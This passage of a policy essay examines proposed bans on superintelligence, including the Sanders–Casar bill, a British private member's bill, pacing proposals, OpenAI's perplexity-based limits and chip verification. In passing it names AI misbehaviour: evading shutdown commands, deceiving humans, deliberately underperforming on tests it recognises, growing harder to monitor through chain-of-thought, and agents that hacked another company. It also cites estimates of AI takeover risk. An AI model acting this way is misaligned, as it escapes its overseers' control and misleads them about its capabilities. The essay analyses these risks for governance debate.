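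The earlier wording would have permanently banned AGI, because it covered systems that merely equalled people. The later wording sets a higher bar, though still a lower one than the 2025 Statement, which covers only AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that surpassed people in most fields but performed badly in a few would be illegal under the bill but might be legal under the Statement. The sponsors' wording also leaves open whether "human" performance means that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, which could make a difference of years in when AI crosses the threshold. Max Tegmark gave a much more extreme example of superintelligence in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, imagining a cluster of AIs that together were smarter than all eight billion people.

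A system also counts as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". This criterion doesn't compare the system with human intelligence, so it could cover one that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at everything else. It would aim the law directly at the harm people fear, but a regulator would have to judge whether a system had this ability without a full test of it.

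The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are easier to observe. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* between them list these abilities:

- evading commands to shut down;
- carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks;
- helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
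- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions, including through recursive self-improvement.

A regulator could act on any of these before a company built a superintelligence, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect only when it was too late to enforce. But including them makes the prohibition much wider, and critics say it covers existing systems.

HK01 also reports that nobody could own or fund a forbidden system. This would cover investors who pay for the work without doing any of it.

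### The pause and the new department

The bill would also pause work on any system short of superintelligence that was trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens of training data. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but only to identify models whose developers must take extra precautions.

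As The Standard describes the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose), or deploy systems they had not yet released. They could apparently keep selling models already on the market. Read literally, though, the rule would stop a company from retraining one of those models to remove a dangerous flaw, which the sponsors presumably do not want.

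The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established its safety rules. The president would choose its secretary, and a board of experts would advise the department. Companies would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get approval before deploying it. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

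The secretary would adjust the compute threshold every year. Some such power is necessary, because algorithmic progress would soon let developers build dangerous systems using less compute than a fixed threshold. But one presidential appointee could then greatly widen or narrow what the law covers.

Tying the end of the pause to staffing would let the president and senators influence its length without consulting scientists or voters about whether the next generation of models was safe. A president who wanted development to resume would have good reason to fill the department quickly and write lenient rules. One who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty, and senators could prolong it by refusing to confirm a secretary.

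Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals acting outside a company. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive set out to build a superintelligence. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who took no part in the decisions would face a ten-year ban from the industry instead of prison. A company could lose its permission to operate, forfeit its assets and intellectual property, and be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

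Finally, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, using export controls and working with allies. The new department would pursue those agreements with the State Department. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. The domestic ban would apply even before any agreement was reached. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

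### Who could lift the ban

The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in March, quote both of the 2025 Statement's conditions in full. The bill would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. In September, Sanders and Casar wrote a ban that left out both conditions and included no way to end the ban.

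| Measure | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Statement | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Construction of new AI data centres | A law with safeguards against AI's dangers |
| Sanders–Casar bill, pause | Work on systems above 10²⁵ operations | A staffed department with safety rules |
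| Sanders–Casar bill, ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor characteristics | Repeal by a later Congress |

Even a permanent ban can end, because no Congress can stop a later one from repealing it. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that reversing the ban would take new legislation. Congress could repeal a conditional ban just as easily, so a law modelled on the Statement could end either by repeal or by meeting its conditions, while the Sanders–Casar ban could end only by repeal.

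This makes the law much simpler. Nobody has to decide how broad a scientific consensus must be or choose a panel to certify it, and companies have no panel to lobby. Investors would also have less reason to keep a half-finished project ready for when the conditions were met. Repeal would still be a kind of collective decision, since elected representatives would have to vote for it in public.

Repealing a ban would be a collective decision, but it would not require any evidence of safety. A Congress frightened by a foreign rival could repeal the ban while most researchers still expected a disaster. Conditions in the law could not legally prevent this, though they would give opponents of repeal a standard that Congress had already accepted.

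Repeal could also be too hard. Both chambers would have to agree, the president would have to sign, and ending debate on a bill in the Senate normally takes 60 of the 100 members. Forty-one senators could therefore keep the ban in place long after scientists and most of the public had accepted superintelligence. Safety researchers would have no stated target to work towards, and people who think superintelligence could one day be safe would have to support a law that makes no allowance for it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is closer to the Statement's position than to a ban with no end. Similarly, in the October 2025 poll, slightly more people wanted proof of safety first than wanted superhuman AI never to be built.

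A law could combine the two designs by requiring Congress to vote on lifting the ban, within a fixed time and without amendments, once an independent panel had found a scientific consensus on safety. Congress has often used a similar procedure for trade agreements. Scientists could then force a vote but not decide the outcome, and a few senators could not block the vote indefinitely. Congress would still be deciding for the rest of the world, and no American statute can solve that problem.

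### The British bill

Sobel argued for his bill mainly on national security grounds. In his speech, quoted by Pinsent Masons, he called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". He said it could seize control of critical infrastructure and run influence operations, and that a truly sovereign country could not allow anyone to develop it.

Like the Statement, Sobel's proposal is aimed at development. But his argument from sovereignty leads to a somewhat different conclusion. If the problem with superintelligence is that nobody commands it, proof that it could be controlled would answer his objection, whether or not the public wanted it. The Statement would still require public buy-in.

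His bill is a private member's bill, meaning one from an MP who is not a minister. He appears to have used the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher propose a new bill in a short speech on a Tuesday or Wednesday. One opponent may reply, and the House then votes on whether to let the MP introduce the bill. That vote doesn't commit anyone to the bill's contents, and MPs often haven't written the full text by then.

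The next stage is a debate on a Friday set aside for private members' bills. Bills from MPs who won an annual ballot go first and usually use up the available time. When the time runs out, a single MP can block any remaining bill by calling out "object". Bills that have not passed by the end of the parliamentary session lapse. Very few ten-minute-rule bills become law, and those that do nearly always have the government's support or at least consent.

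Backbenchers use them anyway because they put a demand on the record, show ministers who supports it and sometimes prepare the way for a government bill. In 1997 the Labour MP Michael Foster introduced a private member's bill to ban hunting with dogs. It won a large majority at its first full debate but ran out of time, and Parliament passed a ban in 2004 after the government took up the issue. Sobel's bill could succeed in a similar way only if ministers adopted the idea. Foster, however, had a high place in the ballot and the support of hundreds of MPs.

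Andrea Miotti's group ControlAI has spent years seeking support among British politicians. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the Commons and Lords had backed its campaign, but the statement they supported asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, a milder demand than Sobel's. The group says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, already contained much of what Sanders and Casar later proposed. It would prohibit superintelligence, along with AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their controlled environments, and would require licenses for other powerful models. Its first phase aimed to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, while governments set up international institutions and scientists learned how to control advanced AI. A fixed term avoids the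 argument over who judges whether there is a consensus, but it ends whether or not the science is ready.

### Pacing as the rival route

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called on governments to pace the development of frontier AI. Dario Amodei took up the idea in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. On 30 November he proposed legislation, and OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Anthropic accompanied Amodei's proposals with a six-week delay in training.

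The delay hurts a company in a close race, but it is very short. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five months in cybersecurity. A six-week delay is about a fifth of the first period and a little over a quarter of the second. One company's delay also doesn't slow its competitors, which is why the employees addressed their letter to governments.

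Fist and colleagues, who evaluated the letter for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, explain how a government could pace AI if it became necessary:

1. The government states in advance what level of automated AI research would probably create severe risks.
2. It requires enough transparency from companies to know when one of them passes that level.
3. If a company does, the government gives it incentives to move people and computers away from the most dangerous research.
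4. The company uses them instead to make further automation safer, or to spread the benefits of AI that already exists.

They aren't certain that even this would do more good than harm. Their 23 recommendations are meant to be worth adopting even if AI research never becomes fully automated. These include better technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other, and stronger defences against disruption caused by AI. They also want to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain time to manage the risks.

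The Sanders–Casar bill would fail some of their tests. They want any measure to avoid creating a new regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies, and to impose little burden if the danger turns out not to be real. A new department that could dissolve companies and a pause on every large model are hard to reconcile with either aim. Sanders and Casar could answer that a regulator without such powers can't stop a company worth a trillion dollars, and that light precautions suit a small risk better than a danger of extinction.

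Pacing lets companies continue until there is evidence that they have crossed a dangerous threshold, whereas the Sanders–Casar ban would forbid superintelligence whatever the evidence. Its licensing rules would also require developers of less capable systems to show that those systems are safe. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach is necessary".

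### Does slowing down remove the danger?

Miotti's objection that a slower path still ends in the same danger is strongest if nobody can control a system far more capable than humanity. In that case, building one in 2035 is no safer than building one in 2028. A promise to slow down may also satisfy politicians who would otherwise consider a ban.

In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply when it matters most. He thinks a government that tried to shut AI down tomorrow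 would have little idea which projects to stop or whether they had stopped. On this argument, slowing down now would help build the tools that a prohibition would need.

How much the extra time is worth depends on what researchers achieve with it. Take Christiano's 50%, and borrow Bostrom's assumption that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year:

| Length of delay | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | Research removes 10% a year |
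|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 49.9% | 49.4% |
| Five years | 47.5% | 29.5% |
| Twenty years | 40.9% | 6.1% |

Miotti is nearly right in the middle column, where even a 20-year delay leaves most of the danger. In the last column, he is wrong about long delays but right about delays as short as Anthropic's. Researchers don't know which column describes the real world. The table also slightly overstates the benefit of pacing, because it assumes that research continues at the same rate while companies hold back models that researchers might want to study.

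Even in the best case, somebody has to decide whether a remaining risk of about 6% is acceptable. Amodei's three steps would slow companies down and let outsiders inspect their work, but they wouldn't give the public or scientists a vote on whether to finish it. Pacing therefore can't replace the collective decision that the Statement's signatories want, though it might give people more time to make it. A legislature could both set the pace and make that decision. The Sanders–Casar bill takes a similar approach, with pause and licensing rules to control the pace of weaker systems and a ban on superintelligence.

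### Where the measures stood in December 2026

No country had enacted any of these proposals by December 2026. S. 5493 was with the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and H.R. 10538 was with the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Sobel's bill had not become law. Amodei's proposals would not bind Anthropic or anyone else unless Congress turned them into a statute.

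Sanders argued for a ban in a Senate speech on 2 December. He plans to reintroduce his bill in January 2027, because unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends and the new one meets on 3 January. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the House bill's original sponsors, wants the pause, regulation and the ban at the top of her party's agenda on the first day. In late November she said action "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

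The Democrats' victory in November improves the bill's chances of a hearing, since the majority party chairs the committees and decides which bills they consider. The bill is still far from becoming law. Its sponsors would need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and President Trump, who opposes such limits, could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Reintroducing the bill gives Sanders and Casar a chance to revise the definition they changed in September and to add a condition for ending the ban, which the bill now lacks.

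## Can the decision be separated from ordinary AI progress?

Critics doubt that anyone will ever make a distinct decision to build superintelligence, as a ban on it assumes. AI companies improve their systems in many small steps. One update makes a model better at finding bugs in software, the next lets it work longer without help, and customers pay for both. Engineers don't have to believe that a particular update creates superintelligence, and they couldn't easily tell if it did. If a thousand such steps lead from today's assistants to a system that outperforms everyone, a ban on the last step alone would forbid something almost identical to the step before it, and extending the ban to every step would stop AI progress.

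Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from August 2025, considers the possibility that reaching AGI will take long, hard work and that people who look back for the key insights won't find any. OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made a related argument in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023. They called superintelligence "inherently part of the technological path we are on" and thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime.

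### Small steps and large decisions

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"* that governments mostly work by small steps and are often right to. An official who tried to rank every value and compare every possible policy would never finish. So officials compare a few options that differ slightly from the present policy, choose one that enough people accept, and correct its mistakes later. People who disagree about ultimate goals can still agree on the next step. This describes AI development quite well, since an engineer who wants to cure cancer and an investor who wants a return can both approve the next model. But Lindblom's method makes sense only if people can correct their mistakes, and they might not be able to after losing control of a superintelligence.

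The sociologist Amitai Etzioni replied in 1967 that a few large decisions set the context for the small ones. In most years Congress changed the American defence budget only slightly, but the decision to fight in Korea had roughly doubled the budget's share of national output, and the small changes of the following decade started from that new level. Etzioni recommended a method he called mixed scanning, in which decision-makers survey the whole field broadly and examine in detail only the choices that set a direction.

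AI companies make large decisions of this kind too. In a July 2025 letter, reprinted in SV Daily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta aimed for "personal superintelligence" for everyone and had the money and expertise to build the infrastructure. A company also commits itself when it orders data centres years in advance or hands over its research to its own models. Executives can also stop, as when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. So people choose whether to pursue superintelligence, even if no single update creates it. A prohibition still has to meet the harder requirement of specifying which systems it forbids.

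### Where a law could draw the line

The most direct approach is to compare AI systems with people on a long list of tasks and forbid any system that does better on most of them. This fits the 2025 Statement's concern and would still allow chess programs. But it misses a system that is mediocre at most work and brilliant at hacking. It also can't identify a forbidden system until someone has built it. Even then, a system that recognised the test might do badly on purpose. A law that named particular tests would also soon need new ones. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, noted that AI had matched people on long-standing tests of image recognition, speech recognition and language understanding, then caught up unexpectedly fast on newer tests, including science questions that take experts hours to answer even with Google.

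A law could instead list dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers or designing a pathogen. Such a law would have covered the OpenAI agents that hacked another company in the summer of 2026, whether or not anyone considered them superintelligent. But regulators can only list dangers they have thought of. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities from coming models, but he writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that he doesn't know what they will be and that the company may not be testing for them. Many dangerous skills are also useful, since a model that can find security holes for a hospital to repair can also find them for a thief.

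Training compute is the only one of these measures that a developer can calculate before training starts. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill's pause would therefore cover new systems no more capable than one that millions of people have used for years. The threshold would also miss small, specialised models. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, used a family of models called Evo to design working viruses that infect only bacteria. Training the largest Evo model, which has 40 billion parameters, on about 9 trillion tokens of DNA took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, a fifth of the threshold. As algorithms improve, increasingly capable systems would also fall below it.

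Representative Greg Casar has recently favoured a line at automated AI research. According to Reason, he posted "Ban RSI" in November 2026, meaning recursive self-improvement, and said that a "skinny bill" against it might win Republican support. Such a law would aim at the process most likely to turn gradual progress into a sudden leap. The trouble is that programmers have been automating parts of their own work for decades, so the law would have to say how much automation is too much. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast:

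| Share of research automated | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Real gains would be smaller, because experiments take time whoever designs them. But the table shows that a ban on fully automated research would be too weak, because it would allow the twentyfold speed-up at 95% automation, when people would still do some of the work. Pachocki also thinks AI could speed up progress abruptly without replacing the last human researcher, which is the usual focus. It could do this by contributing to one part of the work, the algorithms for pretraining (the text-prediction stage of training). He considers an avalanche of such advances conceivable as soon as 2027.

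Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed classifying AI systems by three properties in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. A system has high autonomy if it can pursue a goal for long periods without supervision, high generality if it can handle many kinds of task, and high intelligence if it performs them at least as well as experts. Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that have all three. A driverless taxi is autonomous and skilled but can only drive, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but does little on its own. Under his proposal, both would stay legal, with precautions that depend on the risk. To reinforce these rules, he would limit the compute that anyone may use to train or run a system.

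Aguirre's line leaves room for most of the AI tools that people want. Its weak point is that autonomy is easy to add. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent with a short program that carries out each action the chatbot proposes, gives it the result and prompts it for the next action. A company could therefore sell an AI system that is within the law, and its customers could take it over the line in an afternoon. Companies also have a strong reason to add autonomy themselves, because an assistant that finishes a job is worth more than one that gives advice.

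Applying the five lines to real systems gives roughly these results:

| System | Beats people at most tasks | Dangerous capability | Above 10²⁵ operations | Automates AI research | Aguirre's three properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | No | No | No | No | No |
| Evo | No | Arguably | No | No | No |
| GPT-4 in 2023 | No | Limited | Yes | Slightly | No |
| OpenAI's agents, summer 2026 | Disputed | Yes | Almost certainly | Partly | Probably |

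The lines classify Evo and GPT-4 differently, and these are the kinds of system that make a ban look clumsy. They classify the OpenAI agents much more consistently, but those agents already exist, which creates a different problem for supporters of a prohibition. A line with a comfortable safety margin would now probably sit below the capability of the most advanced systems, so drawing it would mean withdrawing some of them as well as stopping new ones.

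### Does the Sanders–Casar bill ban today's AI?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, on 19 November 2026 that the bill would do exactly that. His argument has three steps:

1. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence.
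2. It lists six of these. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking.
3. The sponsors' own press release says that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers.

Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could argue about whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that the bill doesn't qualify "automate" in this way.

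The bill's main definition of superintelligence, AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, doesn't clearly cover anything in use. Schlangen's argument gets its support from the precursor clause, whose wording on hacking is hard to get around after the summer of 2026. The wording on research leaves more room for doubt. A defence lawyer could argue that "automate" means automating the whole process, and American courts tend to resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. But a prosecutor could quote the sponsors' press release in reply.

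If Schlangen is right, the bill also undermines its own pause, because the precursor clause would make it a crime to possess many of the models that the pause apparently leaves on the market. The sponsors may not have intended this. According to their release in the Orlando Advocate, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expected companies to repair existing systems rather than destroy them. They could fix the problem by giving companies a deadline for repairs and by defining recursive self-improvement, a term the bill uses once and leaves undefined.

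Supporters can defend the broad wording as a precaution, and Casar says in the same release that he wants an immediate halt to AI developing new AI in place of humans. That position is coherent, but it goes much further than the bill's title suggests. Voters who tell a pollster they support a ban on superintelligence have not agreed to give up models they already use. The wording is also risky for developers, who may discover a forbidden capability only after training a model, when they already possess an illegal system.

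### Why "better than humans at most tasks" has no date

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had worked with the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that the proof has passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. Common Dreams still described the claim as unverified.

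People drew different conclusions from the news. Elon Musk announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reported. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. He thought AI systems no longer lacked intelligence, only know-how in particular fields, practical infrastructure and experiments. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, said there was no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger was the people who controlled the technology.

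Part of the disagreement comes from the unevenness of AI's abilities. A computer can check a proof in hours, so developers can train a model on a great many attempts. New drugs and peace negotiations take much longer to check, and a system that surpasses every mathematician may be far behind an experienced nurse or diplomat. A law that covered AI better than humans at "most" tasks would therefore need an official list of tasks, and whoever wrote the list would largely determine when the law began to apply.

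Suppose the list has ten fields of work, and AI overtakes the best specialists in one field a year from 2024 to 2033. It is ahead in most fields by 2029 and in all of them by 2033. Now suppose a committee splits each of the first three fields in two, for example by counting algebra and geometry separately. The list then has 13 fields, and AI is ahead in seven of them by 2027. The legal date is now two years earlier, although the technology is the same. Requiring AI to succeed 99% of the time would make the date later.

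### OpenAI's proposal for a moving limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a series of lines in place of a single one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The reason is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The process would work roughly like this:

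1. Developers agree on a capability threshold that none of them will cross for now.
2. They agree on the safeguards they would need before going further.
3. Once a developer demonstrates those safeguards, progress continues to the next threshold.
4. The limits rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable themselves.

The first test would be monitorability, meaning how reliably people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now often rely on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. In his essay of 22 November, he suggests that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

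OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model predicts a two-word text one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16, the same as if it had given each word a probability of 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by that typical probability, so here it is 4, and the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI counts tokens instead of words and reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is about 1.39 in this example and zero for a perfect predictor.

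Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, which convert as follows if he used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do:

| OpenAI's models | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
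| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative capabilities, so far unknown |

Perplexity fell smoothly while abilities appeared abruptly, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. This strengthens the case for setting limits early, since a small and apparently routine improvement may bring a dangerous ability. It also means that a regulator can't tell from a given score how dangerous a model is.

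A clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute threshold is that it accounts for progress from both larger computers and better pretraining methods, whether people or AI systems find those methods. But Pachocki himself lists four problems with it.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI measured its score on internal code that its competitors don't have. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a page, each with a total log-loss of 200. If one company's software divides the page into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the first model scores 0.8 per token and the second scores 1.0. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but companies would still train on different data, and their models could do better on text that resembled it. Microsoft's head of AI also said that scores from different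 laboratories were not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki believes that developers could find ways to compare their models if they were open with one another. A neutral tester with a secret text would probably help, since companies couldn't train on it.

Perplexity also doesn't capture advances made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. A perplexity limit would have registered almost none of OpenAI's progress in that period, so OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations.

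Pachocki's other two caveats are that predicting text is not a task anyone cares about in itself and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even in principle. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, equal drops in the score would not mean equal gains in ability. Going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the remaining error, while going from 0.99 to 0.94 would have removed only about an eighth.

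Another problem with using perplexity to limit AI "relative to people" is that human scores are not a useful baseline for measuring how far ahead a model is. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which were far less capable than people at almost everything else.

Neither document specifies a number for the first limit, a date, a judge or a penalty. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He and Brockman write that society must answer the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they describe standards for developers and give the public no way to answer it.

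Even so, the proposal deals with gradual progress better than a single definition does. Developers would have to stop and justify themselves several times along the way, so nobody would have to identify the moment superintelligence begins. The proposal also marks a change since 2023, when Altman and Brockman thought trying to stop superintelligence would be too risky. They now say they would rather never build it than lose control of the future. Supporters of the 2025 Statement could adopt the same series of limits and add a law to enforce them and a public vote before the later ones, both of which the proposal lacks.

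### Cautious limits and what they cost

Gradual AI progress doesn't make a ban on superintelligence impossible, though it does make any particular line partly arbitrary. Laws often set a fixed limit on something that varies by degree. Alcohol impairs driving gradually, but legislatures set a blood-alcohol limit as a proxy for impairment because police can measure alcohol more easily than they can judge how well someone would have driven. Some people over the limit would have got home safely, and most countries accept that unfairness to have a rule that everyone can follow.

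A compute limit is harder to set than a drink-driving limit. Legislators can study thousands of crashes and see how the risk rises with each drink, but nobody has similar data for superintelligence, so a cautious limit has to be very low. Suppose experts think a system could become uncontrollable somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ operations. A limit at the bottom of that range is safe if they are right, but if the true danger point is at the top, the law forbids harmless systems across a thousandfold range of compute. A limit in the middle forbids fewer harmless systems but might allow an uncontrollable one.

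A low limit would hurt some people with a lot at stake. Viruses like those designed with Evo might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, and models that find security holes help protect power grids and hospitals. A low limit could also make developers less careful if they focus on staying just under it instead of making their systems safe. Lawmakers can reduce these harms by licensing systems above the limit rather than banning them, and by raising the limit when evidence supports it. But each exception gives companies something to lobby for and makes the limit less clear.

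How much harmless work to give up depends mainly on how bad the worst outcome is. A rule that stopped a hundred safe projects to prevent one harmful one would be foolish if the danger were a few bad investments, but it could be sensible if the danger is extinction, provided the rule prevents it. Karnofsky points out that it is hard to regulate risks that don't exist yet, but that waiting until scientists understand them thoroughly could mean waiting until the risk of catastrophe is already too high.

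### Is the choice already slipping past?

Wang's essay of 22 November suggests that little time is left. He wrote that the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable were probably solved, and that AI would soon automate AI research, which he considered much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis. He found it hard to imagine people controlling unrestricted self-improvement or a system 1,000 times smarter than they are. He expected humanity's actions over the next year to matter greatly.

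If Wang is right, the objection from small steps becomes stronger. The remaining work would be a great deal of engineering that companies are already paying for, with no scientific breakthrough left for a parliament to debate. But Wang rejects the conclusion that nobody can choose. He criticised his own industry for "lazy thinking" in assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduced a later post in which he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and that leaders mattered more than ever.

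Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of the essay but noted that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating a deal with China to make the halt international, so that society could discuss what to do next. He thought Wang had avoided this alternative because it would take power away from the industry's leaders.

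Wang defended Meta's record, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months to improve safety, and that Zuckerberg had called on all companies to use the vast majority of their compute to serve customers rather than for self-improvement. Limiting the share of compute used for self-improvement would be useful, because executives decide how to divide compute and an auditor could in principle check. But the total amount used for self-improvement could still grow. If a company kept the share at 10% while doubling its data centres every year, that amount would also double every year.

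The decisions that shape AI development are therefore still visible. Directors approve data centres, executives allocate compute, and research leaders decide how much of their work to give to AI. Each of them can still say no, as OpenAI's leaders did for a time in September. Refusing will be harder once investors have paid for the data centres and the researchers who could do the work without AI have moved on. If the public waits for a single clear decision about superintelligence, companies may already have made most of it through their budgets.

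## Could anyone verify that a prohibition was being obeyed?

Much of the money companies commit to superintelligence goes on chips and data centres, which inspectors can find and count. Without that physical evidence, checking compliance would be close to hopeless. Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to stop building unless they can check that the others have stopped too, since a country that kept its word could fall behind one that cheated.

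### What inspectors could look for

A developer needs chips, a training run and research, and the chips are the easiest to check. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a yardstick, draws about 700 watts. A site with 10,000 of them needs roughly 10 megawatts of power and a lot of cooling equipment.

The chips also come from very few places. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and follow it to its data centre. China is building its own supply chain, which would need the same monitoring.

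Training runs are harder to check, because a chip looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a simpler version of this problem that nuclear inspectors once faced. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument measures how dangerous an AI system will be.

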